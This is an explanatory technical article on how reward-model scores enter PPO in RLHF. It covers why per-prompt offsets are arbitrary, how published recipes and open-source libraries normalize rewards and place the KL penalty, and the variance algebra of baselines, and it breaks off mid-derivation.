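# Global reward normalization and learned value baselines in PPO-based RLHF

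## How a reward model's scores reach PPO, and why their zero point is arbitrary

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs, for tasks where nobody can write down a good objective by hand. Early RLHF systems mostly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. PPO needs a numerical reward for every output the language model produces. In RLHF, a separate neural network called the reward model supplies it, and developers train that network on comparisons between pairs of outputs.

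When a reward model learns from comparisons, the difference between its scores for two answers to the same prompt indicates which answer people prefer. The level of the scores is arbitrary and may be high for one prompt and low for the next. PPO trains on batches that mix many prompts, so practitioners add corrections. Global reward normalization shifts or rescales rewards by the same numbers for every prompt. A learned value baseline is another network that predicts the reward for each prompt, so that only the difference between the actual and predicted reward drives the update. How much either correction can do depends on what the comparisons leave undetermined and where the scores enter PPO's calculations.

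### From comparisons to scores

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the procedure into three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences for a reward model, then optimize the language model against that reward model. Summarization is an early and well-documented case. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) first produced supervised models by fine-tuning GPT-3-style models on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, from a filtered set of 123,169 posts. They then collected 64,832 comparisons by showing hired labelers a post with two candidate summaries and asking which was better. After the reinforcement learning stage, labelers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43%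 for a supervised model ten times its size.

*From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory (Zhao, 2026), gives a practical reason to ask raters for comparisons even though grades would carry more information. A rater who cannot decide whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 can often say with confidence which of two answers is more accurate or safer. The resulting data contain no absolute grades, so scores have to be derived from the comparisons.

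The usual tool is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength, and the probability that an item wins is its share of the two strengths. If one writes the strength of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as $e^{r(x,y)}$, that share depends only on the gap $d$ between the two scores, and the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ becomes

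$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d), \qquad d=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2), \qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

A gap of 0 between the scores means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training then consists of finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. With $y^+$ for the answer that the labeler chose and $y^-$ for the other, this amounts to minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss,

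$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\big].$$

Stiennon and colleagues built their reward model by adding to the supervised model a layer that outputs one number, and minimized this loss in a single pass over the comparisons.

Now add to every score for a prompt the same quantity $a(x)$, which may be different for every prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + a(x),$$
$$r'(x,y^+) - r'(x,y^-) = r(x,y^+) + a(x) - r(x,y^-) - a(x) = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-).$$

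Adding a function $a(x)$ of the prompt to the reward changes neither the loss nor any predicted preference. In Zhao's words, the "zero level is arbitrary for each prompt". Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by such a function. They point out that, given one answer to each of two different prompts, one can choose $a(x)$ to make either answer score higher, and no amount of preference data can show which choice is right. They therefore advise against comparing scores across prompts at all.

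The usual quality checks can't detect these shifts. An appendix of *Poolwise* (2026), a paper on evaluating reward models across prompts, shows that adding a different constant to each prompt's scores leaves accuracy on held-out pairs and every ranking within a prompt unchanged, while the share of total score variance that lies between prompts can take any value from 0 up to (but not including) 1. A developer who monitors only pairwise accuracy would not notice offsets much larger than the differences between answers. The offsets are arbitrary because developers train the model on comparisons. If they instead fit the same network to absolute ratings by regression, the squared error penalizes any gap between the network's average score for a prompt and the raters' average, which pulls the level toward a definite value.

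Stiennon and colleagues describe the reward model's output as the log odds that a summary is the better one. Strictly, those odds are defined only relative to another summary. A score of 2 gives the log odds of being preferred to a summary of the same post that scores 0, and the comparisons do not determine which summary would score 0.

The loss does not constrain the level for each prompt, but the level need not be large or random in a real reward model. The network computes all its scores with shared weights, so the level depends on initialization, the order of the training data, and the features that help separate good answers from bad. It could be small, or it could track something sensible, such as the prompt's difficulty.

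### Offset and scale

It helps to split the score into parts:

$$r(x,y) = a(x) + s(x)\,u(x,y).$$

The prompt offset $a(x)$ is the part of the score that all answers to a prompt share. The prompt scale $s(x)$, a positive number, stretches or shrinks the differences between those answers. The remaining term, $u(x,y)$, is how good an answer is relative to the others. The split needs a convention to be unique, and a convenient one is to require that $u$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the answers that the language model currently gives to $x$. Then $a(x)$ is the average score on that prompt and $s(x)$ is the standard deviation of the scores.

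Put this into the Bradley–Terry model and the offset disappears while the scale stays:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(x)\,[u(x,y_1)-u(x,y_2)]\big).$$

Even infinite preference data would not determine the offset of $s(x)$, but the data do constrain its scale. If labelers split 73 to 27 on a pair and the model matches that split, doubling $s(x)$ makes it predict 88 to 12, which raises the loss.

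Preference data show how predictable the labelers' choices are, which depends on more than the quality of the answers. Zhao lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, the raters' expertise and disagreement about values as other factors. Stiennon and colleagues found that the least proficient labelers agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, and the most proficient agreed about 85% of the time on the easiest. These are agreement rates, not preference probabilities, but they give a rough sense of the range. A reward model that fits a 65–35 split scores the two answers 0.62 apart, and one that fits an 85–15 split scores them 1.73 apart, nearly three times as far. Noise alone can shrink the gap between the same two answers. Suppose 90% of careful labelers prefer one answer, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2. If one label in five is a coin flip, the observed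 rate drops to 82% and the fitted gap to 1.5.

Calibration, the match between predicted and actual preference rates, also matters. When all the labels on some kind of prompt favor the same kind of response, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores widens, so the final gap depends on how long and how hard the developers train the reward model.

The scale doesn't track importance either. Labelers without medical training may split almost evenly on two answers about a drug dose, which makes $s(x)$ small, but agree unanimously about which of two tables looks tidier, which makes it large. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), which is about making models answer alike when only an irrelevant detail of the prompt changes, also notes that adding a constant to the rewards under one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and that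 rewards under different prompts aren't guaranteed to share a scale.

### From scores to weight updates

In reinforcement learning the model in training goes by the name of policy, written $\pi$. RLHF does not push the policy toward high scores without restraint. Stiennon and colleagues, like most who followed them, maximized

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)},$$

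where $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model that training started from. The subtracted term is the KL penalty. Its average is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy near the outputs on which the reward model had training data. Zhao derives what the ideal policy under this objective looks like: it is proportional to $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. A large $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy close to its starting point, a small one lets it concentrate on the top-scoring answers, and the units of $r$ matter because $r$ enters only as a multiple of $\beta$.

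To get from this objective to a change of weights, write $y_t$ for the $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word) of an answer and $h_t$ for the prompt together with the tokens before $y_t$. The policy gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t \,\nabla \log \pi(y_t\mid h_t)\Big],$$

and its job is to turn a judgement $\Psi_t$ into a direction for the weights: a positive $\Psi_t$ makes the token more likely in that context, a negative one less likely. The simplest choice for $\Psi_t$ is the total reward of the answer. This is correct on average and very noisy. If all rewards happen to be positive, every sampled answer gets a push upwards, good or bad, and only the accumulation of many samples sorts them out.

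Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces that noise. A baseline is any quantity $b(h_t)$ that does not depend on the token $y_t$. Subtracting it does not change the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one. PPO learns its baseline with a value network (or critic), which reads $h_t$ and predicts the remaining reward, $V(h_t)$. Developers train this network to minimize the squared error between its predictions and the rewards received. Stiennon and colleagues initialized it with the reward model's weights and kept its parameters separate from the policy's so that its early updates could not damage the policy.

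Subtracting the value network's prediction leaves the advantage, which measures how much better a token did than predicted from that point. PPO makes the token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Estimating the advantage of a single token is awkward, since the reward model scores only the complete answer. In the usual set-up each token pays its own share of the KL penalty and the last token also receives the whole score. John Schulman and colleagues proposed generalized advantage estimation (GAE) in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), to trade noise in the rewards against errors in the value network. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, write it for language models as

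$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, and $\delta_t$ is a prediction error, equal to that reward plus the value network's new forecast minus its old one. The discount factor $\gamma$ is normally 1 in RLHF. With $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate forecasts cancel and the advantage is the actual remaining reward minus $V(h_t)$, which is noisy but depends little on the value network. With $\lambda = 0$ the advantage is just $\delta_t$, which is steadier but only as good as the network's forecasts. Stiennon and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$, which behaves much like $\lambda = 1$ only for tokens near the end of the answer. In a 40-token summary, the last prediction error, which contains the reward model's score, enters the first token's advantage with a weight of about 0.14. The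 rest of the score's influence on that advantage passes through the value network's intermediate forecasts.

Finally, PPO reuses each batch for several gradient steps (four passes in the summarization work), and it needs some protection against moving too far on old data. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of token $y_t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. PPO maximizes the clipped objective

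$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big],$$

which goes flat once a token with a positive advantage has become more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before, or one with a negative advantage less than $1-\varepsilon$ times. Inside those limits it is an ordinary policy gradient step.

In Zheng and colleagues' version of PPO, the policy writes answers, the current value network supplies the advantages, the policy updates, and the value network fits the new returns last. So the baseline for a batch has learned only from earlier batches.

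### Many prompts in one batch

Lambert writes RLHF's estimate as an average over $B$ prompts with one sampled answer each. Stiennon and colleagues used batches of 512 for their smaller model and 256 for the larger one, and Zheng and colleagues sampled 128 at a time. Some other algorithms draw several answers per prompt and use their average score as the baseline. That is impossible with one answer per prompt, and the batch contains no information that distinguishes a poor answer to a prompt with a high offset from a good answer to a prompt with a low one.

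For example, prompt A might have offset 5 and prompt B offset −5, both with scale 1. The policy's answer to A is one standard deviation worse than its average answer there and scores 4. Its answer to B is one standard deviation better than average and scores −4. The batch has mean 0 and standard deviation 4, so standardizing the rewards gives +1 for the bad answer and −1 for the good one. If PPO used these as advantages, it would make the bad answer more likely. If a value network had learned both offsets, subtracting its predictions from the raw scores would give −1 and +1, which have the correct signs. If it had learned only half of each offset, the results would be +1.5 and −1.5, which still have the wrong signs.

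Real offsets may be much smaller than this, and over many batches the errors average out in the expected gradient. But PPO computes each update from a finite batch, where the errors may not cancel. Wu and colleagues prove that PPO can make different updates for two reward functions that agree on every human preference, even when it starts from the same value network.

Differences in reward scale between prompts are a separate problem, which remains even if the value baseline predicts each prompt's average reward perfectly. If prompt A has scale 1 and prompt B has scale 3, answers that are equally good relative to their own prompts get advantages of 1 and 3. B then has three times the weight in the update, perhaps only because labelers agreed more often about prompts like B.

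Developers can subtract a constant from the reward model's output, divide rewards by a batch or running standard deviation, train the value network better, or standardize the advantages. Which parts of $a(x)$ and $s(x)$ does each fix remove?

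## What published systems do to rewards before and during PPO

The best-documented PPO recipes apply the same normalization constants to the scores of every prompt. This can remove the average offset and bring the overall spread of scores to a chosen value, but it does not remove the variation in $a(x)$ between prompts or change the ratios between their scales $s(x)$. The recipes differ in whose outputs they use to compute the constants, whether the constants change during training, and whether they apply the KL penalty before or after any rescaling of the reward.

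### Constants that developers fix before PPO starts

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles. Labelers picked the best of four outputs for each prompt. The loss extends the Bradley–Terry loss to four candidates, so adding the same constant to all four scores leaves it unchanged too. Before PPO, the researchers shifted and scaled the reward model so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1 on the initial language model's answers to the task's prompts.

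Their code does this with a gain $g$ and a bias $b$, and returns $g\,r(x,y)+b$ as the score. If the raw scores on the sampled answers have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma}, \qquad b = -\frac{\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Raw scores with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 give $g = 0.5$ and $b = -1.5$. According to *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (ICLR Blogposts), the code runs this step once before reward model training and once after, both times on answers from the same fixed model.

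Ziegler and colleagues normalized rewards to keep their scale consistent across training. In their online setup, they kept collecting labels while PPO ran and retrained the reward model 19 times, each time with a freshly initialized output layer. Without normalization, successive reward models could have had quite different zero points and spreads, and each switch would have changed the value network's targets and the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward.

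The normalized scale also makes hand-set rewards interpretable. In the story task, a continuation without a period between its 16th and 24th tokens received a fixed reward of −1, one standard deviation below the average reward for the starting model's outputs.

Stiennon and colleagues shifted the reward model's scores, as Ziegler and colleagues had in 2019, but did not rescale them. At the end of reward model training they set the mean score of the reference summaries to 0, so a score of 0 corresponds roughly to an average human summary. In the 2019 work it corresponded to an average model output. Without rescaling, a gap of 1 between two summaries of the same post still corresponds to a 73% preference for the higher-scoring one. After Ziegler and colleagues' scaling, a gap of 1 is one standard deviation of the starting model's scores and no longer corresponds to a particular preference rate.

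InstructGPT, the instruction-following model that OpenAI built from GPT-3, has the same kind of bias. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the mean score of their labelers' demonstrations to 0 before reinforcement learning, because the reward model's "loss is invariant to shifts in reward". The loss is also invariant to a separate shift for each prompt, so the same reasoning would justify per-prompt shifts, but they used one constant for a varied set of prompts. Labelers classified about 46% of the reward model's prompts as open-ended generation, 12% as open questions, 11% as brainstorming and 4% as summarization.

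The demonstrations also came from different prompts than the ones PPO used. Labelers answered about 13,000 prompts, some of which they had written themselves, while PPO ran on 31,000 prompts, all from customers. If the two sets differ in their average offset, the mean reward on PPO's prompts is not exactly 0, even for answers as good as the demonstrations.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the summarization work with open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and they describe the mechanics. They scored every reference summary in the supervised dataset, averaged the scores, and stored the result as a bias in the reward model's output layer. A bias is a number that the layer adds, so the stored value has to be the negative of the mean. In pseudocode, the fixed bias is

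```
# once, after reward model training
b = mean of r(x, y_ref) over all demonstrations (x, y_ref)

# for every answer during PPO
score = r(x, y) - b
```

Since their PPO prompts are the same posts, the average holds on the prompts that PPO uses.

Under the split from the previous section, $b$ equals the average of $a(x)$ plus the average of $s(x)\,u(x,y_{\text{ref}})$. Prompts A and B from before have offsets 5 and −5. If their reference answers are of average quality, they score 5 and −5, so the bias is 0 and subtracting it changes nothing. If the offsets were 15 and 5, the bias would be 10 and the corrected scores would again be 5 and −5.

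The reward model in the summarization work scores a summary at its end-of-text token, so a summary that never ends has no valid score. Huang and colleagues give it a hand-set reward of −1, and they suspect Stiennon and colleagues did too. For one Reddit post that Huang and colleagues print, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave the reference summary −1.66 and the supervised model's summary −3.42, so an unfinished summary would have earned 2.4 points more than the supervised model's finished one. The low scores may reflect a low offset for the post or two poor summaries, but in either case the effect of the −1 penalty depends on the prompt.

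Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without PPO, in 2023. Their paper describes the earlier normalization as zero mean "for all x". Read literally, that means a separate correction for every prompt, which would remove $a(x)$ entirely, but the recipes use one constant for all prompts. A per-prompt correction would have been easy to build for the summarization data, where every post has a reference, by subtracting the reference's score from the score of the policy's summary. It would also have made each post's zero point depend on the quality of its reference.

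### Statistics that move during training

Besides its frozen gain and bias, the 2019 code contains a function called `whiten`, which Huang and colleagues reprint. For a list of numbers with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, it computes $(v-m)/s$ for each number $v$, and then, if the caller has set `shift_mean=False`, adds $m$ back. The code uses that setting for rewards:

```
# for every minibatch
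m = mean(rewards)
s = std(rewards)
rewards = (rewards - m) / s + m     # shift_mean=False
# shift_mean=True leaves out the final "+ m"
```

Huang and colleagues write that `shift_mean=True` restores the mean, but in their code `shift_mean=False` does. With `False`, rewards of 3, 5 and 7 become 3.78, 5 and 6.22, whereas dividing by $s$ alone would give 1.84, 3.06 and 4.29. With `True`, the function performs ordinary batch standardization, as in the previous section's example with A and B.

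The effect of `whiten` depends on which list it receives. In a run that Huang and colleagues logged, the rewards for one summary are a KL penalty at each token and the reward model's score, 4.50, at the last one. If `whiten` acts on that list, as the variable's name suggests, then $m$ and $s$ are computed over tokens, most of which have rewards near zero.

Suppose every answer has 40 tokens, the KL charges are negligible, and the final scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.9. The standard deviation over tokens is then $1.9/\sqrt{40} = 0.30$, so whitening multiplies the scores by 3.3 rather than dividing them by 1.9. If the scores average 4.5 with the same spread, the standard deviation over tokens rises to 0.76 and the factor falls to 1.3. The average score therefore changes how strongly whitening stretches the differences between answers, even though the comparisons leave that average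 arbitrary. A reference bias that brings the average near zero also changes the factor, and the factor drifts as the policy's scores rise during training.

In the per-token case, adding $m$ back makes each token's reward $v/s + m(1-1/s)$. With the numbers just given, the second term is about −0.035, so it lowers an answer's total reward by about 0.35 for every ten tokens. This may help explain why Huang and colleagues found that whitening, which they list as optional, made summaries shorter.

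The other moving variety keeps a record of past rewards. Zheng and colleagues built their version of PPO, called PPO-max, after comparing several such treatments. One of them, reward scaling, comes from PPO work outside language models. It divides each reward by the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum of rewards and subtracts nothing. PPO-max instead normalizes and clips:

$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma(r)},\,-\delta,\,\delta\Big),$$

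where Zheng and colleagues take the mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma(r)$ from the historical record, and where the KL penalty enters afterwards. One way to write this, with the standard running formulas for a mean and a variance, is

```
n = 0; mean = 0; M2 = 0

for each batch of scores:
    for each score v in the batch:
        n    = n + 1
        d    = v - mean
        mean = mean + d / n
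        M2   = M2 + d * (v - mean)
    sd = sqrt(M2 / n)
    for each score v in the batch:
        z = clip((v - mean) / sd, -delta, delta)
        reward = z - eta * KL
```

Running statistics that weight all past batches equally lag behind the policy. If the average score climbs steadily from 0 to 4 over a run, the running mean at the end is 2. With a standard deviation of 1.9 within each batch, the running standard deviation is about 2.2, so an answer that is average for the final policy gets a normalized reward of about +0.9. Giving old batches less weight would reduce the lag. Either way, the same answer to the same prompt gets different rewards at different points in the run, whereas a frozen bias keeps its reward constant.

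Clipping erases differences between rewards, which no shift or rescaling can do. Zheng and colleagues tried a clip of $\delta = 0.3$, among other settings. If the normalized scores followed a bell curve, 76% of them would lie beyond that limit, and PPO would receive little more than the sign of most scores. When offsets between prompts are large, the sign would depend mostly on the prompt. If a prompt's answers all score around 1.5 standard deviations above the historical mean and differ from one another by a few tenths, every one of them gets exactly 0.3. PPO then can't tell the good answers from the bad, and a better value network would not help. Zheng and colleagues advise a looser clip together with other constraints on the policy. Their 20,000 helpfulness and 8,000 harmlessness training prompts shared one historical mean.

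### Whether the KL penalty comes before or after the rescaling

Write $K$ for the log-ratio that the KL penalty multiplies by $\beta$, and suppose a recipe divides by a standard deviation $s$. If the division comes last, it applies to both parts of the reward:

$$\frac{r-\beta K}{s}.$$

The balance between score and penalty stays as it was. If the penalty comes last, the reward is

$$\frac{r}{s}-\beta K = \frac{1}{s}\,\big(r - s\beta K\big),$$

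which is the original objective with a penalty $s$ times as strong, all divided by $s$. With a raw standard deviation of 2, normalizing and then subtracting a penalty with $\beta = 0.05$ restrains the policy as much as $\beta = 0.1$ would on the raw scores.

Ziegler and colleagues subtract the penalty from the normalized score, so their $\beta$ is in units of the standard deviation of the starting model's scores. This makes it easier to reuse a coefficient with another reward model. Huang and colleagues, who use only a bias, ran all three model sizes with $\beta = 0.05$, although the reward scores on their validation set had standard deviations of about 1.7, 1.4 and 1.9 for the 1-, 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models. One standard deviation of reward therefore offsets 38 nats (the unit of $K$) of divergence with the largest model but only 27 with the middle one. Normalizing to unit variance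 first would have made this 20 nats for every size.

KL penalty coefficients from different papers are hard to compare because the penalty's effect depends on the scale of the reward scores. Zheng and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05 and found the penalty critical for stability. They contrast this with Anthropic, which had used 0.001 and seen little effect. The coefficients alone are not enough to determine how much of that disagreement comes from the penalty and how much from the units of the scores.

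When a recipe computes the standard deviation of rewards over many prompts, the result includes the variation in offsets between prompts. Suppose rewards for answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and the offsets have a standard deviation of 2. The pooled standard deviation is then $\sqrt{1+4} = 2.24$. Dividing by it shrinks the standard deviation among answers to the same prompt to 0.45, so a penalty applied afterwards is 2.24 times as strong relative to the differences that show which answer is better. Arbitrary offsets can therefore tighten the constraint on the policy even if the value network later predicts all of them.

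Ziegler and colleagues had a way to make the units matter less. In some experiments they let $\beta$ vary so that the policy's divergence from the starting model would reach a chosen target:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{\text{KL}_t-\text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

If the policy strays too far, the controller raises $\beta$ by at most 2% per step. If the rewards doubled in scale, $\beta$ would also have to double, which could take about 35 steps. The runs on the style tasks processed 2 million answers in batches of 1,024, or nearly 2,000 batches, so the controller has ample time if it acts once per batch. However, it uses the same $\beta$ for all prompts, so it can correct only for the overall scale of the rewards.

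The table sorts the recipes by these choices.

| Recipe | Outputs that supply the statistics | Frozen or moving | What changes | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, gain and bias | Samples from the starting model | Frozen for each reward model | Mean 0, variance 1 | After |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reference summaries | Frozen | Mean 0 | After |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labeler demonstrations | Frozen | Mean 0 | After |
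| Huang and colleagues, bias | Reference summaries | Frozen | Mean 0 | After |
| `whiten` on rewards, optional | Current minibatch | Moving | Variance 1, mean kept | Apparently before |
| Zheng and colleagues, PPO-max | Policy's answers so far | Moving | Mean 0, variance 1, then clipping | After |

Recipes that only shift the scores get the same result whether they add the constant before or after subtracting the penalty.

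### Defaults in open-source libraries

A developer who starts from a current library gets less reward normalization than a reader of the papers might expect. TRL is Hugging Face's library for training language models with reinforcement learning and related methods. Its *PPO Trainer* documentation for version 1.9 (2026) lists `whiten_rewards` as `False` and the KL coefficient as 0.05. The trainer follows Huang and colleagues' implementation and is in the library's experimental section. Its configuration has no setting for a reward gain, a reference bias or a clip on rewards, so a run has a reference bias only if the developer has already built one into the reward model.

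TRL's optional `missing_eos_penalty` treats unfinished answers more carefully than the −1 rule. It subtracts a fixed amount from the score of an answer that lacks an end-of-text token. Unlike a fixed replacement score, this makes the reward for ending an answer the same on every prompt, whatever the prompt's offset.

Version 0.5 of verl, a library whose code carries ByteDance's copyright, subtracts the KL penalty from the raw scores and passes the result to generalized advantage estimation. Its main PPO functions do not normalize rewards. The function that estimates advantages computes the value network's targets first, then whitens the advantages over the batch. The targets therefore stay in the reward model's units, and the value network has to learn their offsets and scales. Whitening divides the score and the penalty by the same number, so it does not change the balance between them.

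OpenRLHF, another open-source framework, offers reward normalization as an option. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the tricks for stable PPO training but gives no formula. The launch script for a 70-billion-parameter model turns it on with the flag `--normalize_reward` and sets the initial KL coefficient to 0.01. OpenRLHF also normalizes advantages with statistics pooled across all processors, whereas Zheng and colleagues describe normalizing them with each minibatch's own statistics. In 2026, OpenRLHF's project page still gives PPO with a full value network as the default way to estimate advantages.

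These libraries do contain code that adjusts scores separately for each prompt. verl, for example, has functions that group answers by prompt, subtract each group's mean score and in some cases divide by its standard deviation. These functions are for critic-free methods, which sample several answers to the same prompt. verl's PPO code leaves the prompt offsets to the value network.

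## What the algebra says about shifts, rescaling and baselines

A prompt's reward offset adds nothing to the policy gradient on average, however large it is. It does add noise to every finite-batch estimate, and the variance of that noise grows with the square of the offset. Dividing all rewards by the same number doesn't help, because it shrinks the noise and the signal by the same factor.

### Why an offset cancels on average

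Take a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ that the policy samples with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, and leave the KL penalty aside for now. Write

$$z(x,y)=\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)$$

for the direction in weight space that makes this answer more likely. (Statisticians call $z$ the score, an unfortunate name here, since reward models also produce scores.) The policy gradient for the prompt is the average of $r(x,y)\,z(x,y)$ over the policy's answers. The offset's share of that average is

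$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[a(x)\,z(x,y)\big]=a(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}=a(x)\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)=a(x)\,\nabla 1=0.$$

The offset is the same for every answer, so it comes out of the sum. The probabilities then cancel, leaving the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always one. Less formally, a positive offset pushes up the probability of every answer to the prompt, but the probabilities can't all rise together.

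Weaver and Tao (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (which first appeared in 2001), prove in two lines that subtracting a constant baseline does not bias the policy gradient, and credit Ronald Williams with the result. They add that Peter Marbach and John Tsitsiklis warned in 1998 of a bias proportional to the distance between the baseline and the average reward, but did not notice that the constant of proportionality is zero. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same for a baseline that varies with the state. In language generation the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, so the offsets can differ arbitrarily between prompts without biasing the gradient.

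Two ways of rewriting the gradient make the cancellation visible. Wu and colleagues use the policy's own average reward on the prompt as the baseline and arrive at

$$\nabla J(x)=\sum_{y_1,y_2}\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)\,\nabla\pi(y_1\mid x).$$

The true gradient therefore depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt, which are also the only thing the Bradley–Terry loss constrains. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write the gradient as a covariance. With the split into offset, scale and relative quality, it becomes

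$$\nabla J(x)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(r(x,y),\,z(x,y)\big)=s(x)\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(u(x,y),\,z(x,y)\big).$$

Adding a constant to a variable doesn't change its covariance with other variables, and multiplying the variable by a constant multiplies those covariances by the same constant. So the offset drops out and the scale remains as a factor.

The proof allows the baseline to depend on the prompt, or on anything else that is independent of the sampled answer once the prompt is fixed (*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, 2026). A batch mean slightly violates this condition because it includes each answer's own reward. With one answer to each of $B$ prompts, subtracting the batch mean multiplies the expected gradient by $(B-1)/B$. For a batch of 256, this shrinks the gradient by 0.4% without changing its direction. PPO also departs from the proof's assumptions when it clips probability ratios and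 when GAE relies on the predictions of an imperfect value network.

### How much noise an offset adds

A training step never sees the average over all answers. It sees one answer per prompt, and the estimate from that answer is $g=r(x,y)\,z(x,y)$. Since $g$ is a vector, take its variance to be the sum of the variances of its components:

$$\mathrm{Var}(g)=\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^2-\|\mathbb{E}\,g\|^2.$$

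The second term does not contain the offset, by the proof above. Putting $r=a+su$ into the first term gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^2=a^2F+2\,a\,s\,C+s^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[u^2\|z\|^2\big],\qquad F=\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|^2,\quad C=\mathbb{E}\big[u\,\|z\|^2\big].$$

The offset contributes $a^2F+2asC$ to the variance. $F$ measures how large the direction vectors are for this prompt. $C$ measures whether better answers tend to have larger direction vectors than worse ones, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. When $C$ is not zero, a small offset of the right sign makes the second term negative and reduces the variance slightly. For large offsets, $a^2F$ outweighs the second term and the variance increases. Han and Hu derive the same expression for an arbitrary baseline $b$, with $a$ replaced by $a-b$, the part of the offset that the baseline does not remove.

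An example with whole numbers shows the sizes involved. Prompt A now has offset 10 and prompt B has offset −10. Each prompt has two possible responses, one with quality $+1$ and one with quality $-1$, and both prompts have scale 1. A single number $\theta$ for each prompt, its logit, sets the probability of the better response:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}.$$

At the start, $\theta=0$ and both responses are equally likely. The derivative of the log-probability is then $z=+0.5$ for the better response and $z=-0.5$ for the worse one, so $F=0.25$ and $C=0$.

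On prompt A the better response earns 11 and the worse one earns 9. If the policy samples the better one, the gradient is $11\times 0.5=5.5$. If it samples the worse one, the gradient is $9\times(-0.5)=-4.5$, and the update makes the worse response *more* likely because its reward is positive. The mean of the two gradients is 0.5, which is correct, and the standard deviation is 5. This matches the formula for the variance, $a^2F=100\times 0.25=25$. Prompt B has the same mean and standard deviation, with the roles of the two responses swapped.

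The signal is a tenth of the noise. Averaging over $n$ answers divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt n$, so the noise in the average is as small as the signal only after 100 answers to prompt A. Even then, the average gradient points the wrong way about one time in seven.

Offsets of 10 and −10 do not cancel when both prompts are in the same batch, because each offset multiplies its own random $z$. If the two prompts share one logit and the batch holds one answer to each, the averaged gradient has variance 12.5, the same as if both offsets were +10.

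### The baseline with the least variance

Subtracting a baseline $b(x)$ turns the offset's contribution into $(a-b)^2F+2(a-b)sC$. This is a parabola in $b$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$b^*(x)=a(x)+s(x)\,\frac{C}{F}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\|z(x,y)\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\,\|z(x,y)\|^2}.$$

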